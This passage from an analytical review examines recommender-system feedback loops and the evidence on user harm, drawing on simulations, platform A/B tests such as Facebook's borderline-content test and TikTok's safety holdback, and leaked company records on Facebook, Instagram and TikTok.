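The initial model raised a false alarm for 20% of survivors. When doctors always believed the model, this false positive rate kept climbing over about 50 updates, even though Adam and colleagues reset the alarm threshold after every update to bring the rate back to 20%. They reset it using data that already contained the false alarms, as a hospital would have to.

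The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, did not reveal the problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. It stayed flat because the model still ranked patients in nearly the same order, even though the cutoff between "likely to die" and "likely to live" moved to a different point in the ranking.

How the model was updated made a large difference:

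- The false positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch.
- It rose most slowly when the original training data stayed in the mix.
- Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst choices, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a change in the hospital's record system.

Hardt's analysis, described above, found a drawback to keeping old data. The two results are compatible because the old data contained the error in Hardt's example, whereas here they were the only data the model had not influenced.

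The assumption that doctors trust the model completely is extreme. If every false alarm led to a death, the first round alone would raise mortality from 10% to about 28%, which any hospital would notice. The effect was much smaller when doctors were more sceptical. The simulation is better evidence for the mechanism, and for the weakness of AUC as a warning sign, than for the size of the problem.

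One model can also distort the data used to train another. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation of this from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so a new model trained to predict death learns from misleading data. Similarly, if a separate tool protected a feed's heavy viewers from distress, heavy viewing would look harmless in the data.

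### Harm from a feed that shows nothing harmful

Chee and colleagues studied a recommender that can identify every harmful item and never shows one. At each step, the user either accepts a recommended item or turns it down and picks from everything available, including harmful items on other sites. The chance of a harmful choice is the chance that the user turns the recommendation down, multiplied by the chance that the item picked instead is harmful.

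Chee and colleagues proved that clicks and safety never conflict in their model if users' tastes are fixed. Suppose 10% of the choices a user makes after declining a recommendation are harmful, and the user accepts cooking clips 80% of the time and workout clips 85% of the time. Recommending a cooking clip then leads to a harmful choice 2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a workout clip, so the clips the user is more likely to click are also safer. With fixed tastes, showing the highest-scoring items is optimal however heavily the platform penalises harm.

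Now suppose that each choice shifts the user's taste towards the item chosen. Workout clips resemble the extreme dieting videos available elsewhere, so after months of workout clips, 30% of the user's outside choices are harmful. Months of cooking clips would have lowered the figure to 5%. The overall chance of a harmful choice is now 4.5% with workout clips and 1% with cooking clips. The platform has shown nothing harmful in either case, and a system that uses only acceptance rates still selects the workout clips.

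An obvious correction can fail badly: the system chooses the best recommendations for the user's current tastes, works out what tastes they would lead to, and chooses again. Each round treats tastes as fixed, so the system picks the top-scoring items whatever the penalty for harm. Chee and colleagues proved that the result can fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy.

Their own method calculates how a change in the recommendations would shift the user's eventual tastes, and adjusts the recommendations accordingly. They tested it on five film genres, with 100 films and 100 users from MovieLens in each. A film counted as harmful if the parental guide on IMDb, a film database, rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. The simulation involved no retraining and compared policies after tastes had settled. The table shows results for two of the genres.

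| Policy | Action: accepted | Action: harmful choice | Fantasy: accepted | Fantasy: harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for changing tastes | 81.0% | 5.5% | 64.9% | 3.4% |
| Alternates | 77.4% | 7.0% | 66.2% | 3.4% |
| Treats tastes as fixed | 77.8% | 7.1% | 60.3% | 4.0% |
| Recommends at random | 48.7% | 16.2% | 22.3% | 8.2% |

For action films, accounting for changing tastes reduced harmful choices by more than a fifth compared with treating tastes as fixed, and users also accepted more recommendations. For fantasy films, the alternating method was just as safe and got slightly more clicks. The failure in the proof is a worst case, and the results for these films were far from it.

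The gain also came more from users turning down fewer recommendations than from their choosing harmful films less often when they did turn one down. Dividing the averages in the table suggests that, when users turned down an action film, about 29% of their outside choices were harmful under the best policy, compared with 32% under the policy that treats tastes as fixed.

In this model, all harm happens outside the feed, so a more engaging feed protects users unless it shifts their tastes the wrong way. This explains why random recommendations did so badly. The result may not hold for a video feed if watching it causes harm, for example through lost sleep, because keeping users there could then make things worse.

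### Two years of partly followed recommendations

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) varied the share of recommendations that simulated users followed from 0% to 100%. The simulation used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. It covered eight recommenders, each retrained monthly for 24 months. When simulated users ignored the recommendations, they chose from a pool that was 40% generally popular items, 40% items from their own history and 20% unfamiliar ones.

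The Gini coefficient, used here to measure concentration, is 0 when consumption is spread evenly and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. For the recommender that concentrated Amazon purchases most, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases. On Last.fm, where listening was spread over many more items, overlap rose by 15% at most.

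At the end of the two years, users who followed more recommendations generally had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. But within every simulation, the variety of individual users' consumption fell from month to month. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in variety is an illusion created by comparing end points.

The monthly decline also occurred when nobody followed any recommendations, so it is harder to blame on the recommender than they suggest. Much of the decline probably comes from the assumption that users habitually return to popular and familiar items. Similarly, if a study of harm found that low mood and heavy viewing became more closely linked over two years, researchers would need a comparison without the recommender to know whether it was responsible.

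### Signals that ordinary users did not produce

Some newer recommenders use language models to describe users, invent training examples or pick items. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested one system of each kind on film, book and Yelp business data over five rounds of retraining. By default, simulated users consumed everything the system recommended.

The system that wrote user profiles often made things up. It got the occupation wrong for 93% of 5,400 MovieLens users, the age group for 74% and the gender for 25%. It labelled many users "film critic", an occupation that does not appear in the dataset. The profiles influenced what the recommender learned, but retraining did not correct them or make them much worse. The error rate for occupations stayed above 93%, for example, and the share of MovieLens users labelled male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%.

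The system that used a language model to pick items invented between 4% and 13% of its recommendations, depending on the dataset. It also increasingly split MovieLens users into two groups, even though both groups had watched nearly the same mix of genres. The distance between the groups in the model's internal representation grew from 3.73 to 9.29 over the five rounds, while a conventional recommender showed little or no such trend.

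This is the opposite of the convergence in the older simulations, and it may be more worrying for proxies. If a system separates people for reasons unrelated to their tastes, it could send them different content, and the arbitrary label would then predict what they had seen. Park and colleagues did not test whether this led to harm. The distance also has no natural unit, and it would rise if all the model's internal numbers grew.

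They suspect that the model was reinforcing itself. For 86% to 92% of users, the past item it weighted most heavily was one it had recommended earlier. When real choices replaced half of the recommended items in the training data, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%. A model that favoured recent items would produce a similar pattern, because its own recommendations made up all of the recent items in the first case and half in the second. The real choices did improve accuracy, as the share of relevant films that the system found rose by 24% over the five rounds with them but fell by up to 6% without them.

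Organised groups can also supply signals. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated 200 accounts, some of which worked together to promote 40 of 1,000 items. Over 30 steps, the coordinated accounts generated 1,120 interactions with those items. The study measured the share of places in ordinary users' top-ten lists that the promoted items occupied, and compared it with the share in an otherwise identical run without the campaign.

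The campaign had almost no effect when recommendations were random. When items were ranked by popularity, it raised the promoted items' share by 3 percentage points on news data, 14 on film data and 47 on music data. With a more sophisticated model, retrained during the campaign, it had no effect when fake profiles were added at a rate of 15% or less, but raised the share by about 3.5 points at 25%. A test with a small campaign could therefore have missed the system's vulnerability to a larger one.

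A campaign promoting a dangerous diet could cause harm through a popularity signal in this way. However, Li and colleagues stress that they measured reach, and that being shown an item does not mean a person was persuaded or harmed by it.

### How the assumptions drive the results

| Study | Simulated people | Response to recommendations | Do tastes change? | Rounds of training or updating | Main measures |
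|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | 100 artificial users | Choose one item per step, by appeal and position | No | 1 or about 90 | Overlap, value to users |
| Mansoury and colleagues | 6,040 film raters | Accept according to rank alone | Only in the system's record | 20 | Popularity, shift in genres |
| Burghardt and Lerman | 4,000 artificial users | Fixed probability for each item | No | 200 | Stability of popularity, error |
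| Adam and colleagues | Intensive-care patients | Doctors believe all or some predictions | Not applicable | About 50 | False positives |
| Chee and colleagues | 100 film raters per genre | Accept, or choose elsewhere | Yes, towards items consumed | None | Clicks, harmful choices |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | 1,021 shoppers, 366 listeners | Follow 0% to 100% | Own choices follow past habits and popularity | 24 | Concentration, variety |
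| Park and colleagues | 1,143 to 31,445 users per dataset | Consume all, or half | Not modelled | 5 | Invented facts, popularity, separation |
| Li and colleagues | 200 accounts | React with a probability based on interests and content | Interests fixed | 30 | Reach of promoted items |

Only two of these eight studies measure anything close to harm. Adam and colleagues use deaths, but in a hospital. Chee and colleagues count choices of films with a "Severe" rating, which describes the content rather than any injury to the viewer. The other six measure diversity, popularity, accuracy, stability or reach, all of which can change without harming anyone. None of the eight tracks both a behavioural signal, such as finishing a video, and injury to users through successive rounds of retraining, so this literature has no counterpart to the strengthening signal in the worked example.

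How readily people accept recommendations affects nearly every result. Assuming that they accept every recommendation makes loops look strong, and in Park and colleagues' film test, whether accuracy rose or fell depended on the level of acceptance. Doctors' scepticism similarly weakened the loop. But low acceptance is not always safer, because in Chee and colleagues' simulation, rejecting a recommendation sends the user towards harmful content.

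Few of the response rules have been checked against real behaviour. Li and colleagues tested theirs for news readers by replacing it with a model fitted to real clicks, and the campaign's effect rose from 8.5 to 10.2 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, although the fitted model was only slightly better than chance at predicting which articles people would click.

Assumptions about taste matter even more for harm, because a recommender that never shows harmful items can make users seek them out only by changing what they want. Chee and colleagues assume that recommendations change tastes quickly. In their main tests, a single harmless film supplies half of the user's taste profile at the next step. Someone who repeatedly watched one such film would settle at a profile that was 77% that film and 23% their original taste. When they strengthened the pull of the original taste, the advantage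 of planning for changing tastes shrank. It would take experiments on people to find out how strong that pull is in real viewers.

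## Experiments on live platforms

Random assignment can settle questions that logs and simulations cannot. In logs, people who see many sad videos may have been unhappy already. If a platform randomly chooses who gets a changed feed, the two groups start out alike on average, even in unrecorded traits. Any later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the change. Platforms routinely run such comparisons, known as A/B tests. Few published tests concern feedback loops, and none of those described here has a public result on whether users became unwell.

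### What a short test can miss

A feedback loop may grow too slowly for a short test to detect. In the slow version of the earlier worked example, the vulnerable group finishes 51% of sad videos and 50% of everything else. After 14 daily updates, sad videos have risen from 2% to 2.6% of the group's feed. The group is only a tenth of all users, so the average across everyone has risen only from 2% to 2.06%. A two-week test comparing this feed with one that never retrained would probably find no notable difference, even though sad videos fill about half of the group's feed after 200 updates.

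The other problem is that the test and control groups usually share a model. Suppose a new ranking rule would raise the share of sad videos by ten percentage points if everyone had it, with five points coming directly from the rule and five from retraining on the responses it produces. If the platform tries the rule on 10% of users, retraining adds only half a point, but it does so in everyone's feed. The test group's share rises by 5.5 points and the control group's by 0.5, so the measured difference is five points, or half the true effect. A bigger test group would not help, because the effect of retraining the shared model reaches both groups and cancels out. Training a separate model for each group would get closer to the true effect, but the platform would have to run two systems.

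Luo and colleagues discuss this leakage in their own experiment and add that a video popular among treated users may also rank higher for everyone else. They expect the leak to have been limited, because only 10% of users were treated and each user's feed depends largely on their own history. They also mention the delay from updating models in batches, though elsewhere they describe the system's learning as continuous. Any leak should have made the groups more alike, so they treat their estimates as lower bounds.

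### Showing less borderline content on Facebook

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) combines a theory of how tastes grow with a test on Facebook's video recommender. The theory concerns matrix factorisation, a common technique that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. The better the two lists match, the higher the item's score and the predicted chance that the user will like it.

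The central assumption is that users like items with positive scores more often than the system predicts, and items with negative scores less often. The gap is largest for moderate preferences and shrinks as preferences become stronger. For a user halfway up the paper's scale of sensitivity, an item with a predicted 67% chance of being liked has a true chance of about 83%. When the system raises its estimate to match, the user's chance of liking the item rises again, and the gap reopens.

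Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the catalogue is varied enough, this process has only one equilibrium, where the user has no preferences, and that even the slightest preference moves the system away from it. In simulations where 1% of items were problematic, a user with some initial interest in them was increasingly likely to receive one. The same happened when the share was only 0.1%. Acceptable items that resembled the problematic ones led the user to them.

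As in the work of Jiang and colleagues, the growth follows from the assumption that users' real tastes are always one step ahead of the prediction, so those tastes can never settle.

The live test concerned videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. A classifier estimated how much of this material each user saw. If such material averaged more than 25% of a user's videos for a week, the system multiplied the scores of borderline videos by 0.1 in that user's later sessions. In the simulations, the researchers had slowed the model's learning instead, but they considered that infeasible in a production system. The test lasted three weeks, with about 37,000 users in each of the treated and control groups.

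Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at first. The treated group then saw less and less of it, while its overall interaction with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. The old ranking had apparently given viewing too much weight as a sign of interest. The result also suggests that a safety measure need not reduce engagement, although Kalimeris and colleagues call their evidence on this preliminary.

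The test is weaker evidence about whether tastes had changed, because cutting a video's score by 90% would reduce how often people see it whether or not their tastes had shifted. The gap may have widened gradually because a loop was losing strength, or because users crossed the 25% threshold at different times. A stronger test would have removed the penalty after three weeks and checked whether the treated users still watched less of this material. The experiment also didn't measure harm, since likes and comments are proxies too, and a user can press like more often without being better off.

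### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Luo and colleagues ran an experiment from 29 April to 6 May 2022 and followed users after the intervention ended. The short-video platform had recruited 28 celebrities to record clips of less than 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the system raised the scores of these clips between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. until the user had received one reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others.

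About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, a single short clip, compared with 2% of the control group. Yet the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher during the campaign, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Among people who received a reminder only because of the lottery, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%. People who never opened the app at night showed no change in use, as expected if the boost worked only during those hours.

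Late-night use remained 3.6% to 6.9% above the control group's for eight weeks after the campaign ended. If ordinary late-night use was steady over that time, at least two thirds of the extra use came after the campaign, and a one-week test would not have measured it.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the self-censoring described earlier had led the system to underestimate some users' interest in celebrity content, and that the reminders corrected this by forcing it to explore. Afterwards, the feed shifted towards categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment. Users also watched more of what they were shown in almost every category, which suggests that matching improved generally. Live streams, which the boosted feed did not rank, gained no viewing time.

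The results do not match the predictions perfectly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos in treated users' feeds rose by 3.9% relative to the control group's, while the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6%. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the system would learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates point that way, but the differences between groups of users are small compared with their margins of error.

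Habit is another possible explanation. Someone who starts staying up late may continue without the algorithm's influence, and may watch different things at 3 a.m. than at lunchtime. Luo and colleagues consider habit less likely because the feed changed in such a structured way. The experiment could have tested this directly with a third group that saw the reminders but whose responses the platform left out of the training data.

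Together, the two experiments make it harder to recommend a simple remedy. Engagement rose both when Facebook reduced exposure to one kind of video and when the Chinese platform increased exposure to another. Data from outside the usual loop can correct a model's errors, as the theory of data feedback predicts, but on the Chinese platform the correction probably made the feed harder to stop using. The campaign there was meant to reduce late-night use but increased it. The study did not measure sleep, though late-night use is a fairly direct proxy for sleep loss.

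### Ranking by engagement on Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested what a trained ranking algorithm selects. In February 2023, 806 US users of Twitter (now X) installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the platform's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated both sets, usually mixed in random order. Each person therefore served as their own comparison, and users were not randomly assigned to different groups.

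The tweets the algorithm selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and the political tweets among them expressed 0.75 more. The selected tweets also expressed more hostility towards political opponents, and they made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents. Readers felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall (0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less than the most recent ones (−0.18). When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by these answers, anger and hostility fell. Hostility fell almost entirely because the re-ranking removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

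This study tests the ranking step of the loop at a single moment. It does not test retraining, and it can't establish whether the selected posts became angrier over time. The loop also affected the comparison feed, because the algorithm influences which accounts people follow. The effect on users' feelings may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

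*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) proposes how retraining could make such a mismatch worse. The study compared the values of 715 US users with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. Those posts tended to match the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the ones X's algorithm favoured tended to go against the users' values, with a correlation of −0.15.

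Replies may be part of the reason. People often reply to a post because they disagree with it, so a reply is a poor proxy for approval. But X's ranking gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values, while Republicans' replies leaned slightly the other way. If the system counts replies made in disagreement as signs of interest, it will show users more posts they disagree with, and then count their replies to those posts as further interest.

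Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test. The evidence on individual behaviour is thin, since replies made up 6.8% of recorded engagement, which would be about 65 of the 961 engagements in the labelled data.

### TikTok's holdback

A much larger experiment, at TikTok, became public through litigation. Bloomberg Businessweek's *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions* (2026) describes a confidential document that the company wrote in March 2023 and later gave to opposing lawyers. A court order keeps the document sealed, so the public knows of it mainly from journalists who have seen it.

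In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness. The European Commission also raised concerns about repetition in 2026. By early 2022, 90% of US users had the new version of the algorithm. TikTok kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on an older version as a randomly chosen comparison group, called a holdback. The test ran for up to a year, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026).

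Reports differ on whether these users ever had the protection. Businessweek writes that they "kept the old version", while Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*, writes that TikTok "switched off" the safeguard for them. The difference matters ethically because removing a protection is harder to justify than delaying a new one.

The document is a 14-page review of one account in the holdback. The account belonged to a 16-year-old boy from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly assigned it to the holdback on 25 January. The company reviewed the account a year later, after Businessweek asked about the boy's case.

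The review covered 7,563 videos from the last two weeks of his life, or about 540 a day. It found that 73% had sad or troubled themes but complied with TikTok's rules. These themes ranged from break-ups and loneliness to mental-health struggles and suicide awareness. Almost 10% of the videos broke the rules. The review concluded that the account had fallen into a "filter bubble", and that the company's measures against such bubbles had not applied to it "by design".

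According to the document, the boy mostly searched for sport and comedy, but he also looked for songs about loneliness and hopelessness by well-known musicians. The reviewers thought these searches had probably triggered the recommendations. Searching for a sad song is a very weak sign of danger because many people do it. A feed that responds with thousands of sad videos would turn that weak signal into a large difference in exposure, much as in the worked example.

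None of this establishes that the feed caused his death. Nobody can observe what would have happened with a different feed, and the published figures do not compare him with similar users who had the safeguard. Those users might also have seen many sad videos, because the safeguard was meant to interrupt repetition, not to remove the subject. The videos that broke the rules also point to a failure of moderation, which a limit on repetition might not have fixed.

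Comparing the holdback's two groups could answer part of this question by showing how much the safeguard reduced repeated exposure and whether it led users to spend less time in the app. No results of that comparison are public, whether for exposure, engagement or wellbeing. In a letter dated 19 August 2026, U.S. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok for the complete results by 1 September. Blumenthal was still demanding answers the next day, according to WSHU's *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (2026).

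TikTok told Businessweek that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes were working as intended. It also said that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and had since refined how it conducts such tests, but it gave no details of the changes. In written answers to Congress in 2023, the company said it did not believe that use of the platform had caused users to die by suicide.

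### The allegation about a reset tool

New York State alleges that TikTok experimented on people who tried to use "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations, for instance to escape upsetting videos. According to the state, in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of them, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing, and they believed that they had reset their feeds. TikTok allegedly compared them with people who had the working tool, to study time spent in the app and the effect on advertising revenue.

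*TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that these claims come from a lawsuit that a judge ordered unsealed in October 2026. The complaint quotes an internal message from a product manager who objected that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that." TikTok replied that, like most companies, it regularly tests new products and features to "understand how they work in the real world". It has broadly denied New York's allegations in court.

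The alleged design has a scientific rationale. People who ask for a reset probably differ from those who don't, so a fair comparison has to split the people who ask into two groups. But TikTok could have told some of these users that the tool would arrive in a week and used them as the comparison group. Those users would have known their feeds had not changed and could have closed the app or sought help elsewhere.

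New York also alleges that the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok told users it would reset the algorithm. Even a real reset might not last, because a user whose tastes had not changed would start the same climb as in the worked example.

### Whether to hold back a safety change

The sleep-reminder campaign is a good argument for holdbacks. It looked harmless and even admirable, and without a control group the platform might never have learned that it was keeping people up. When nobody knows whether a safety change will help, the users who go without it may turn out to be better off. Facebook's test also depended on leaving some 37,000 people with a feed that the researchers suspected was worse.

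This argument weakens as confidence in the change grows. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a blog commentary, calls TikTok's 90/10 split odd because Google tends to try new features on a small group first. Giving the change to almost everyone suggests that TikTok already thought it was promising. The commentary's most charitable reading is that engagement was only one consideration and that users with the new version probably saw depressive videos too. A broad launch with a small holdback can also be a reasonable way to protect most people while checking that a promising change works.

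A former TikTok safety worker told Businessweek that such tests are common in the industry, but that ten per cent of US users was much too large a group and that the test should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos.

The required group size depends on what the company wants to learn. The table uses invented numbers for a service with 150 million users, about half of whom open the app on a given day. Suppose a serious harm affects one user in 10,000 each year under the old feed, and the safeguard prevents a tenth of those cases.

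| Users held back for a year | Extra cases of harm in the holdback | Variation in cases due to chance | Margin of error for the share of users active on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (15 million) | 150 | ±80 | ±0.03 percentage points |
| 1% (1.5 million) | 15 | ±24 | ±0.08 percentage points |
| 0.1% (150,000) | 1 or 2 | ±8 | ±0.25 percentage points |

A holdback of 1% or less would be more than enough to measure activity. Only the largest group would be large enough to reliably detect the rare harm, but 150 people would suffer it during the test. A company could reduce that number by checking the results as they came in and ending the test once the benefit was clear. It could also measure repeated exposure, which changes sooner and in far more people than the harm does.

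The quoted parts of TikTok's document describe the choice of the larger group as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics. They do not suggest that the company chose it to detect rare injuries. If TikTok recorded only those core metrics, it could learn from the holdback how the safeguard affected them, but not whether the safeguard protected anyone. The senators asked which metrics TikTok used, whether it had assessed the risks beforehand, and whether it had ever dropped a safety feature because of its effect on engagement. Blumenthal called the test morally wrong and "potentially illegal".

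TikTok's own review recommended cutting the holdback to less than 1% of users and limiting each user's time in it to seven days. According to a warning in an update to the document, even a group one tenth the size had excluded at least 1.8 million US users from the protection. The shorter period would limit how far any one feed could drift, but it would also make slow loops nearly impossible to detect. In the faster version of the worked example, sad videos fill 7% of the vulnerable group's feed after a week of daily updates and 83% after 30 days. A seven-day test would end before the later stage, which the safeguard is supposed to prevent.

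A longer test is easier to defend if the participants are adults who consented and can leave, and if the company keeps protections against the most dangerous content for everyone. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the results might not apply to the whole platform. The results would apply least well to children, who could not take part even though the safeguard was partly meant to protect them.

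## Company records and regulators' investigations

Platforms hold more data on harm than they publish, and some of it has come out through leaks, reporting and official investigations. This evidence is selective, because leaked memos tend to be the ones that embarrass a company, and regulators gather material to support a case. The three cases below concern Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. For each, the main questions are which proxy signal the system used, which harm was at issue, how anyone measured the link between them, and whether the evidence shows a feedback loop or is only consistent with one.

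### Facebook's weight on angry reactions

In 2016, Facebook began letting users respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as a like. From 2017, its ranking algorithm counted each of these reactions as five likes. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported this weighting in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (The Washington Post, 2021), drawing on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed. Posts that attracted many reactions tended to keep people engaged, so the company treated a reaction as a stronger sign of interest than a like.

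The harm in this case was exposure to bad content, not an injury to the reader. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. They measured this association about two years after the weight took effect. Without the same analysis from 2017, nobody can tell whether the loop had strengthened the association or whether it had always been this strong. One employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

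According to a 2020 document, users clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have been worth only about 3% as much as all the likes. But platform-wide totals could hide the signal's effect on ranking, because a ranking compares individual posts, and anger was common on some of them.

Facebook cut the weight in stages. The table applies each weight to two invented posts. For every 1,000 people who see them, the calm post gets 100 likes and 10 angry reactions, and the provocative post gets 60 likes and 30 angry reactions.

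| Date of weight | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Score of calm post | Score of provocative post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 150 | 210 |
| 2018 | 4 | 140 | 180 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 115 | 105 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 100 | 60 |

The provocative post ranks higher whenever an angry reaction is worth more than two likes, so the 2018 cut would not have changed the order of these two posts.

After Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users were about as active as before. This is good evidence that the system's reliance on angry reactions had affected what people saw. That reliance changed because Facebook's staff chose to change the weight.

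### Publishers who changed what they posted

The best evidence for a feedback loop at Facebook comes from reports that publishers and political parties changed what they posted. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions". Under the new formula, a like was worth one point, a reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021) that company researchers had concluded that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and it attributed the change to the algorithm. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook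 that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

This response would create a feedback loop even if readers' tastes did not change. Suppose the party publishes ten posts a week and increases the number of negative ones from five to eight. A follower who sees every post then sees 60% more negative posts, even if they appear in date order. If the feed is ranked by engagement, the extra posts also attract reactions and comments, which enter the training data and give the party further reason to continue.

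An ordinary A/B test would largely miss this effect. If Facebook had tried the new weights on 1% of users, a party would have had almost no reason to rewrite its posts for them. If publishers had responded anyway, the control group would have seen the same new posts as the treated group. The same problem makes it hard to tell what removing the weight achieved. A comparison between users soon after the change would measure the effect of ranking but miss publishers' response, which might take months.

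The loop is still an inference, though a fairly strong one. The weights, publishers' complaints and the effect of setting the angry weight to zero are all documented. But the party's figures are its own estimate, and a campaign team that already wanted to attack its opponents might blame Facebook for doing so. Facebook also changed several weights at once, so the shift in supply can't be attributed to angry reactions in particular. A stronger test would have compared the same publishers' posts on Facebook with their posts on a service that had not changed its ranking.

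### Meta's study of dissatisfied teenagers

Meta, which owns Instagram, came closer to measuring harm in a study during the 2023–24 school year. Horwitz reported on the study for Reuters in October 2025. Researchers asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually sampled the posts those teenagers had seen over three months.

The researchers classed 10.5% of the posts seen by the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies as "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the others. The category included prominent displays of certain body parts, explicit judgements about body types, and material related to disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram's rules did not ban these posts, though parents, teenagers and outside experts had told Meta that they could be harmful.

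The harm here is body dissatisfaction, which the teenagers reported themselves. The proxy signal is harder to identify because Instagram selects many posts by predicting how users will respond, and the reported findings do not establish which response brought these posts into the teenagers' feeds. The study linked exposure to harm but did not cover how a click or a long look leads to exposure.

The link was substantial, but exposure to these posts did not reliably identify dissatisfied teenagers. The dissatisfied group made up 19% of the teenagers and, if everyone in the study saw the same number of posts, received 43% of the posts in this category. More than half went to teenagers who did not often feel bad about their bodies. A company that used exposure to such posts as a warning sign would flag many users who felt fine.

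At least three explanations fit these figures:

- Teenagers who already disliked their bodies may have sought out such posts by searching or following accounts. The feed would then reflect an interest they brought with them.
- A small difference in interest may have grown through repeated recommendation. In the update rule from the worked example, a group that finishes 51% of one kind of video and 50% of everything else would go from 3.3% to 10.5% in about 62 updates. With a 60% completion rate, it would take about seven.
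- The posts may have made some teenagers feel worse. Exposure would then have put them in the dissatisfied group, and this could happen even if the feed had chosen the posts at random.

Meta's researchers cautioned that they could not establish whether posts about thinness made teenagers feel worse about themselves or whether teenagers who already felt bad were looking for such posts. Both can be true at once. A teenager might search for workout advice, receive more and more posts about thinness, feel worse, and then spend longer looking at them.

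The researchers could have used the three-month sample to help separate prior interest from a loop. If they had split it by week, a gap that kept widening would have been evidence of a loop, while a steady gap would have suggested that the feed had already settled or that the teenagers' own choices explained the gap. Sorting the posts by whether they came from followed accounts, searches or recommendations would also have helped. To establish whether the posts caused dissatisfaction, the researchers would have needed a randomised experiment.

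In the study, posts that Meta classed as mature, risky, cruel or showing suffering, together with the body-related posts, made up 27% of what the dissatisfied group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw. This makes it less likely that an interest in dieting or fitness explains the whole difference. The recommender may have shown these teenagers more upsetting material in general because they responded to it, or their distress may have led them to many kinds of it.

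Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch posts that broke its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study. A ranking system cannot reduce exposure to a category of content that it does not detect. Meta replied that the research showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making its platforms safer, and that it had halved the age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025. That reduction might not cover the posts in the study, because much of the body-related material did not break Meta's rules.

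### The Commission's case against TikTok

In its preliminary findings on TikTok, the European Commission went further than Meta's researchers by attributing potential harm to the recommender itself. The proxy signals are watching and liking. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's press release, which says the system takes repeated watching or liking of potentially triggering videos as "positive signs of interest and recommends more of the same". *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson listed the possible harms as stress, sadness, anxiety, low self-esteem, body dissatisfaction, and the worsening of existing eating disorders or other mental health problems.

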